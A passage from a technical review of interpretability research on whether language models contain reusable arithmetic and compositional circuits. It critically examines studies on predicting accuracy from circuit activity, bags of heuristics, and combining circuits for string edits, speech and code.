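Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low and better when loading was high, but even then the outcome was uncertain. De Varda and colleagues therefore conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. Some of this difference comes from how hard the problems were. In Italian, always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time for a typical model. An outcome also becomes harder to predict as its probability rises from near zero towards 50%, whatever causes the rise.

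Loading only estimates the effect of patching, so the researchers also patched the circuit directly. Its effect on the model's preference correlated positively with accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlations were much larger than for random neurons from the same layers. This confirms that the neurons affect the model's preference more on problems it solves, but not that making the model use them would correct its mistakes.

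### Simpler ways to predict success

A circuit would have little practical use as a predictor if simpler measures worked as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four alternatives. Two were probes, simple classifiers trained on 2,000 problems written in digits to predict from the model's activity whether its answer would be right. The others were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the *entropy* of its prediction for the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

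Loading did at least as well as both probes, without needing any labelled answers. Entropy doesn't need labels either, and it was the strongest predictor in all three languages:

| Format | Variation in correctness attributed to loading | Attributed to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading still added significant information in each language after the other measures were included. But entropy is the better measure for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust, and it requires just one run of the model and no knowledge of its circuits.

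### Would a general-purpose part predict success too?

We would also expect this asymmetry from a part that isn't specifically for arithmetic. A computer with too little power will fail at addition, while one with enough power may still fail because of a bug. Low voltage therefore predicts failure better than adequate voltage predicts success, even though the power supply does no arithmetic. If the digit circuit consists largely of neurons that any task with numbers needs, its loading could also predict failure better than success.

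The best evidence that general machinery for reading and writing numbers doesn't explain why loading predicts accuracy comes from a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. De Varda and colleagues extracted one circuit from 1,600 sums in digits that the model got right and another from 400 that it got wrong. The model has to read and write numbers in both cases, so the general machinery should appear in both circuits. Loading on the first circuit correlated with accuracy at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages, but loading on the second correlated at only −0.05 to 0.11. The smaller sample may have made the second circuit noisier, which would also weaken its predictions.

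Another result is more compatible with general machinery. In samples with the same share of correct answers, a circuit from any format predicted success in every other format. Circuits from the word formats predicted success best in word formats, with correlations of up to 0.53, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 in digits. Part of what predicts success may therefore be the ability to read number words.

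The missing control is a circuit from an unrelated task, such as grammar. If loading on that circuit predicted correct sums equally well, the digit circuit's predictive success would not be evidence that it is specifically an arithmetic unit. Kisako and colleagues found that their circuits depended more on the operation than on the notation, which indirectly supports a more specific circuit, but they didn't test whether those circuits predict which sums a model gets right.

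De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the method works, and that finding that two formats engage the same neurons does not show what those neurons compute.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested what shared neurons do in three Llama models. They presented sums as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers separately for each format.

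The overlap between the three rankings peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then fell as the researchers included more. They argue that a large pool of generic neurons would make the overlap rise steadily. This is a reasonable argument against a large pool, but a small set of general-purpose neurons that ranked highly in every format would also produce an early peak. The later fall may partly reflect noise, since neurons with weak effects are harder to rank consistently.

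Replacing the shared neurons' activity with averages quickly damaged performance in all three formats, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues also kept the shared neurons and averaged the rest of the late-layer MLP neurons. Keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons complete the calculation rather than perform all of it.

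Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols. It also corrected 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

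Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit. However, the copied activity comes from late layers at the position where the model is about to answer, so it probably already contains the answer. If a model answers 158 in code but 148 in symbols, copying the activity of neurons that raise the logit of "158" could correct the answer whatever mechanism produced 148. As with the swaps between Llama's calendar tasks, this correction wouldn't establish that the calculation is shared, because the model may only be expressing the results in the same way.

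A model can also represent a number in the same way across two formats without using the same directions in its activity. *Beyond the Readout* compared sums in text with images of the same sums in a Gemma model. Swapping activity along the directions learned from one kind of prompt had only 53% of the normal effect on the other. A single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91%. Counting shared directions would have missed much of this similarity.

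The study also tested whether the similarity arose only because the model was about to write the same digit. When two results had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the part of the activity that the output layer doesn't read left that digit unchanged, but in 78% of cases changed the next digit to match the other result. At least some of the activity therefore represents more than the digit the model is about to write.

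### One procedure or a bag of rules?

Even neurons that are necessary in every format may not form a single unit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each favour certain answers. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range.

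Together, a few such rules can identify an answer. For 226 − 68, the range rule leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and of those, a rule for results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would leave only 158. In the model, each rule adds a little to the logits of the answers that fit it, rather than eliminating candidates in turn, and the model picks the answer with the highest total.

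Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and they could match 91% of these neurons to a rule. To test the rules, they zeroed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems.

This account could explain why high loading doesn't guarantee success, since the right neurons can be active but add too little to the correct answer's logit. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching rules on average than those it got right, but the matching neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

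If the bag-of-heuristics account is correct, a shared "arithmetic circuit" may be many small units that recur together because most sums need several of them. Naganna and colleagues therefore checked whether the shared neurons follow the same rules in symbols, word problems and code. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the classified neurons for addition fell into exactly the same rule families in all three formats, compared with about 5% when they shuffled the labels. For multiplication, the figures were 20% and 2%.

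Neurons look more consistent across formats under a looser measure. For multiplication, the average Jaccard index between a neuron's families in two formats was 0.76, but shuffled labels gave 0.57 because some families are so common. The families are also so broad that a neuron that favours even results in symbols and multiples of five in code would count as consistent, because both rules concern remainders.

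In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue for a more organised procedure, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. For example, replacing the units neurons' activity during 347 + 231 with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, on sums without carrying, such swaps produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

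This doesn't have to conflict with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 follows a narrow rule, but it can also be part of a procedure for finding the last digit. Llama's 28 addition neurons and their repeating responses can be described either way. The claim about units depends on whether the rules work together in a way that lets researchers predict the effect of changing one part. The digit swaps are evidence that they do, though the swaps often failed to produce the intended change.

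### Longer numbers and related tasks

Circuits can also differ within a single format. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 kinds of problem by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun scored every connection's importance for each kind and compared the rankings. The 64 kinds fell into roughly five groups, including one where the first number was longer and one where the second was. Switching the order also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%.

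A general procedure for addition shouldn't depend on the order of the numbers, so this suggests that the model doesn't have one. But the number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same circuit. Sun required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.4 all 64 kinds of problem formed one group.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, studied whether training a model on one task can help it handle longer inputs on another. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. With only this training, the models failed on longer numbers. When the researchers also trained them on subtraction with up to 32 digits, the models could often add longer numbers too, although the results varied considerably between random seeds.

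When the second task used the same format as addition but only required copying the first number, the ability to handle longer inputs didn't transfer, so seeing longer inputs wasn't enough. De Varda and colleagues lack this kind of unrelated control.

To see whether transfer went with shared circuitry, Cai and colleagues ablated each of the model's 36 attention heads and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. They calculated

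difference = average over heads of |accuracy drop on task A − accuracy drop on task B|

During training, this difference tended to fall and rise with the gap between the two tasks' performance across input lengths. This held for pairs of related arithmetic tasks and for pairs of string tasks, such as reversing text, but not for addition paired with copying.

Some of the relationship between shared heads and transfer may be an artifact of the ablation measure, because ablation can't reduce accuracy that is already zero. If the ablation tests included long inputs, a model that could subtract long numbers but not add them would show different accuracy drops even if both tasks used the same heads. Comparing where the heads attend avoids this problem, but that measure tracked transfer only for the arithmetic tasks. Cai and colleagues changed which tasks the models learned, which is good evidence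 that related training causes transfer, but they didn't change which heads the tasks shared, so the evidence that sharing heads causes transfer is only correlational.

### Predicting from a known operation

Researchers can make a more specific prediction if they already know what the model should compute. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made such predictions for five tasks, including the indirect-object task. In that task, the model has to determine whether the right answer is the first or the second name. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents this position.

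For each new prompt, the researchers copied its position signal into prompts the model had already solved. If the model then chose the name in the corresponding position, they predicted that it would answer the new prompt correctly. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%, but their method still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 77% for the best confidence score and 50% for guessing. The method was the best predictor for eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

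This is stronger evidence for a unit than use of a shared circuit, because the test depends on what the signal means as well as on which parts are active. We wouldn't expect a general-purpose part to make the model switch from the first name to the second. However, researchers must know the operation in advance to use the method, and it had less of an advantage on a broad multiple-choice test whose questions share little beyond their format.

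## Building complex tasks from simpler circuits

A programmer who has written a function for addition can call it from anywhere and pass its result to another function. If subcircuits are units in this sense, they should combine as well as recur. Suppose a network has learned to compute a + b, ab and a(a + b). If it computes a(a + b) by adding and then multiplying, it must represent the sum somewhere before it multiplies. For a = 5 and b = 3, the sum is 8 and the answer is 40. Replacing the 8 with an 11 from another input should change the answer to 55.

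Showing that a network can be divided into parts is easier than showing that it computes with those parts. A researcher might isolate one part that adds and another that multiplies, even though the network computes a(a + b) without using either. Most experiments on combining circuits show only that a network can be divided in this way.

### Learning which weights to keep

An early test used *weight masks*. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They chose the mask to minimise

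errors on one operation + penalty for keeping weights

The surviving weights form a module for that operation. Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps everything else.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers through separate inputs and had to give a + b and c + d (mod 100) through separate outputs. One adder could serve for both sums, particularly when the researchers presented one pair of numbers at a time. They found the module for the first sum, deleted it, and tested both sums:

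| Network | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | 4% | 96% |

Both networks were perfectly accurate before the deletion, and guessing would score 1%. They had therefore learned addition twice, with largely separate weights. In a second experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the data enters and leaves the network than on whether the operation is the same.

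They suggest that reuse is difficult because an ordinary network has no separate mechanism for routing data, so the same weights must both route and transform it. A transformer has an advantage because it applies the same weights at every position and its attention heads can route the data.

Csordás and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on commands such as "jump twice", which should produce "JUMP JUMP". After training on the full range of commands, they learned masks on restricted sets, including one where "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The remaining subnetworks did much worse on the excluded combinations. They took this as evidence that the networks use different weights for different combinations instead of general rules. But the mask penalty favors removing any weights the restricted set doesn't need, so the search could reduce a general solution to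 a narrow one.

### Looking for subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts inside a network that had learned only a composite task. The network received four images, each containing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule.

After training the networks, they learned a mask for the "inside" condition alone. If a network has a separate part for this condition, that part on its own should find an odd image that breaks the "inside" condition but not one that breaks only the "touching" condition. With the part deleted, the network should find the second kind of odd image but not the first. Many of the networks behaved this way, as did a small language model trained on similar tasks about grammatical agreement, although nothing in their training had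 encouraged separate parts.

However, the masks also found working parts in untrained networks with random weights. A mask search selects from millions of weights, so it can assemble a part that the network never used. The deletion test was more informative. Deleting the parts found in an untrained image network reduced its performance to chance on both conditions, and deleting those found in the untrained language model often damaged the wrong condition.

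The deletion test gave the trained networks an advantage. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 mask settings and kept the one that gave the clearest separation on validation data. They reused those settings on the random networks rather than choosing the best ones for each. Despite this advantage, three of the six sets of results for their main image network did not differ significantly from those for random networks.

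Each composite rule also had its own newly trained network, so the study can show that a network contains a removable part for "inside", but not that the same part would work in a second rule.

### Joining circuits for string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried to combine the circuits of a single model. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Given A B C D, six of them produce:

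| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The prompt names the operation, as in "echo A B C D". A mask learned for each operation determines which individual activations in the attention and MLP blocks belong to its circuit, and activations outside the circuit are replaced with averages.

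Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of 0.39 / (2 − 0.39) ≈ 0.24. Many of these overlaps may therefore be close to chance. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42, which is above chance for circuits of any size in the study. Yet these three circuits performed worse than most on other operations.

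The repeat circuit could also copy, with 90% accuracy. The copy circuit could not repeat, although repeating a string only requires copying it twice.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by set union, keeping every activation that belonged to either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform the echo task, but their union performed it with 78% accuracy. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33% accuracy on the shift task.

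The unions can't be carrying out their two operations one after the other, even though the results look like new abilities built from old ones. Repeat doubles a string's length and reverse preserves it, so they can't combine to produce echo, which adds exactly one symbol. Swap and reverse can't produce a shift either. Applied to A B C D in any order, any number of times, they give only A B C D, D B C A, D C B A or A C B D.

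A simpler explanation is that the joined circuit contains more of the model. The prompt includes the instruction to perform echo, which the full model does with over 95% accuracy. Joining two circuits restores activations that the test had replaced with averages, including some from the model's own echo circuit. If the repeat and reverse circuits each contained 60% of the echo circuit's components, independently of each other, their union would contain 1 − 0.4² = 84% of them. Joining enough circuits would restore the whole model, whatever each circuit does.

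A random control could test this explanation. Researchers would add randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit, as many as the reverse circuit adds, and check whether echo recovers just as well. The study's main results don't include this comparison.

Adding components can also reduce accuracy. The reverse circuit was 96% accurate on its own task, but its union with the swap circuit was only 45% accurate on that task. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that a union shifts the first circuit's activity towards a state in which the model can perform a different operation but is somewhat worse at the original one. That is compatible with added capacity, since the full model can already perform the different operation.

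The model's training data also contained nested commands, which offer a more direct test. "Reverse echo A B C D" should give D D C B A. If ablating the components used only for echo changed the answer to D C B A, this would be good evidence that the model reverses the output of its echo circuit. The union of the two circuits might lack something that a nested command needs. In the Lean proof models, some components were necessary for combining rules but not for applying a single rule.

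### Feeding one part's output to another

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) kept their parts separate and connected them in sequence. They trained a small feed-forward network on a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with each number written as seven binary digits. During training they penalised the size of the weights, which favours a sparse network but doesn't specify any modules.

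To find the part for each rule, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured the change in that rule's output. They kept the top quarter of weights in each layer, excluding any with a negligible effect. They then computed a(a + b) in two ways:

1. Run the addition part on a and b, round its output to zeros and ones, and feed the result into the multiplication part together with a.
2. Run the squaring and multiplication parts to get a² and ab, round both outputs, and feed them into the addition part.

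For a = 5 and b = 3, the first route gives 8 × 5 = 40 and the second gives 25 + 15 = 40. With the two strongest penalties, both routes matched or beat the full network's answers for a(a + b) without retraining.

The scores count correct binary digits, which makes partial success look better than it is. The last digit of a product is 1 only if both factors are odd, so zeros are more common than ones. A part that always answered zero would get about 57% of the digits right. The weakest full network got 78%, so that part's relative accuracy would be 57 / 78 ≈ 73%. With the stronger penalties, the two routes scored well above 73%, so the parts were doing real arithmetic.

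But the researchers composed the parts themselves by returning the first part's output to the network's input, which the network can't do in a single pass. The same method should work with the intact network, by reading its answer for a + b, feeding that back in with a, and reading its answer for the product. The network must be able to add and multiply and must write its outputs in the same format as its inputs, but it doesn't need modules. The routes also worked when training had no sparsity penalty, although the parts were much larger.

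The experiment therefore shows that the parts still work after researchers cut them out, but not that the network uses them to compute a(a + b), a rule it had learned directly. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether changing an internal value for a + b changes the network's answer. They also didn't try a mismatched part, such as squaring in place of addition. Like the coloured-objects repair, in which Merullo and colleagues set the attention of four heads by hand, the result shows what the parts can do when researchers supply the right input.

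Some of the parts' apparent specialisation comes from the design. Each rule has its own output units, and isolating the addition part deletes the weights leading to the other rules' outputs. The network would therefore fail on those rules even if all five shared every hidden layer.

Better evidence comes from measuring how much each hidden weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score for the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.28 without the sparsity penalty to 0.88 with a strong one, while weights in the first layer remained more widely shared between rules. The penalty therefore helped create the modules, so we can't assume that a model trained without it would have equally distinct parts.

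### Merging 39 speech circuits

The largest of these attempts, *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), started with 15 vowel circuits and 24 consonant circuits from HuBERT, a speech model. Each circuit detects whether a particular sound is present in a syllable.

The first attempt, a plain union of two vowel circuits, performed much worse than running the two separately. Some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others keep 15% to 20%, so the denser circuit dominates the union. A weight that helps detect one vowel can also interfere with detecting another.

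The CircuitTree method merges circuits more cautiously. It rescales the circuits so that dense ones don't dominate, then goes through the model's components in order. Two circuits share the union of their masks for a component only if neither circuit's detection score falls by more than 0.02. The method then merges pairs into groups of four, and so on, keeping any sharing that worked at an earlier stage. The merged circuits identified vowels with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the separate circuits and 86.4% for the full model.

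To transcribe a syllable, another circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the merged circuits then supply the two sounds. This gave the right syllable 64.8% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among the 15 × 24 × 2 = 720 possible combinations.

Wei and colleagues correctly describe transcription as an ability that none of the 39 circuits has individually. The ability comes from the template, which puts a detected consonant next to a detected vowel, rather than from merging the circuits, because the separate circuits reached 66.0% with the same procedure. Merging the circuits compresses them, with a small loss of accuracy.

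At least some of the sounds shared a mask for 99.5% of the components, and all the sounds in a group shared one for 30.3%. The 99.5% doesn't measure how much circuitry the sounds have in common, because two circuits that use entirely different weights can share the union of their masks if the additional weights do no harm.

The researchers made no comparison with random or mismatched parts. HuBERT's training didn't require a separable circuit for each sound, but the researchers used labelled sounds to find the circuits. Lepori and colleagues found in a control that such a search can produce a working part even in an untrained network. Repeating the procedure on HuBERT with random weights would show how much of the transcriber's accuracy depends on what the model learned.

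### Combining a function with a programming language

In the next study, the model does more of the composing itself. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, asked whether coding models represent what a program should do separately from the language it should be written in. They proposed that the model's activity after reading a request is roughly a sum:

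activity ≈ common part + function + language + strategy

Here, strategy means the choice between a loop and a function that calls itself.

Each prompt ended with the same few words. Once the model had read the prompt, the researchers prevented it from attending to the description, so it had to write the program from the activity stored at those final words. They then edited this activity. For example, to change a Java request from adding a number's digits to multiplying them, they would subtract the activity for adding from the activity for multiplying in other languages, average the differences, and add the result to the Java activity. If the sum above is right, the language part cancels out in the subtraction, leaving only the change of function.

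In the hardest of their main tests, Christensen and colleagues started with a prompt that specified neither a function nor a programming language. They added one edit for the function, estimated without the target language, and another for the language, estimated without the target function. The model then had to write a program in the target language that passed six tests of the target function. They report that this worked well in three large transformers (two Gemma models and a Qwen model) and in RWKV-7, a recurrent model. Adding a third edit for strategy made success considerably less likely.

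Added capacity can't explain this result, though it might explain the string-edit unions. The string-edit prompts named an operation that the full model could already perform, whereas this prompt doesn't mention the function or the language, so that information has to come from the edits. A mismatched edit should produce the wrong program and fail the tests. The edits had no comparable effect in an older Pythia model, but that is a weaker control because Pythia had little training on code and might fail for that reason alone.

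The experimenters still add the two edits, but the model turns them into a working program. This is evidence that the model can compute with separate representations of function and language. The result doesn't identify a subcircuit for either, and the two representations may be more like inputs to one program-writing mechanism than two mechanisms joined together.

The success rates were measured under favourable conditions. Christensen and colleagues chose the three transformers that performed best with the description hidden, and four tasks that these models could already do without it. The prompts used to make the edits also described each function in the same words as the prompts being edited, which the researchers say probably helped.

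To check whether the stored activity was just a copy of some text, the researchers had the models read an example program, then transplanted the resulting activity into a prompt without the example. The larger Gemma model wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 cases, none of them identical to the example, although it reproduced the example exactly in 39 of 40 cases when the example was in the prompt. RWKV-7 reproduced the example exactly from the transplanted activity in 35 of 40 cases, so its stored activity may be a copy of the text.

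The parts are not fully independent either. An edit for looping, taken from Haskell, a language with an unusual style, made a model write correct Java in a Haskell-like way, so the edit carried over something about its source language as well as the looping strategy.

Training may determine whether such portable representations form. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences that combined three "functions" with eight "languages". One version could attend only to the last eight tokens, and the other to the whole sequence. Both predicted the sequences almost perfectly, but combining two edits worked 99% of the time in the version with limited attention and 9% of the time in the version with full attention.

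Neither version had built-in modules, but the first had to carry information forward as it lost access to earlier tokens. The second could still attend to the original tokens and stored little at the position the researchers edited. It may still have had reusable representations elsewhere. This explanation also fits the coding models that did best with the description hidden, which are recurrent or have limited attention in some layers.

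Christensen and colleagues tested reuse without editing any activity, joining any parts or supplying an intermediate result. They invented an algorithm and fine-tuned models on it using only Python. The models could then write the algorithm in several other languages, though not reliably in all of them. They must therefore have combined the new algorithm with what they already knew about each language, but the experiment doesn't show which components they used.
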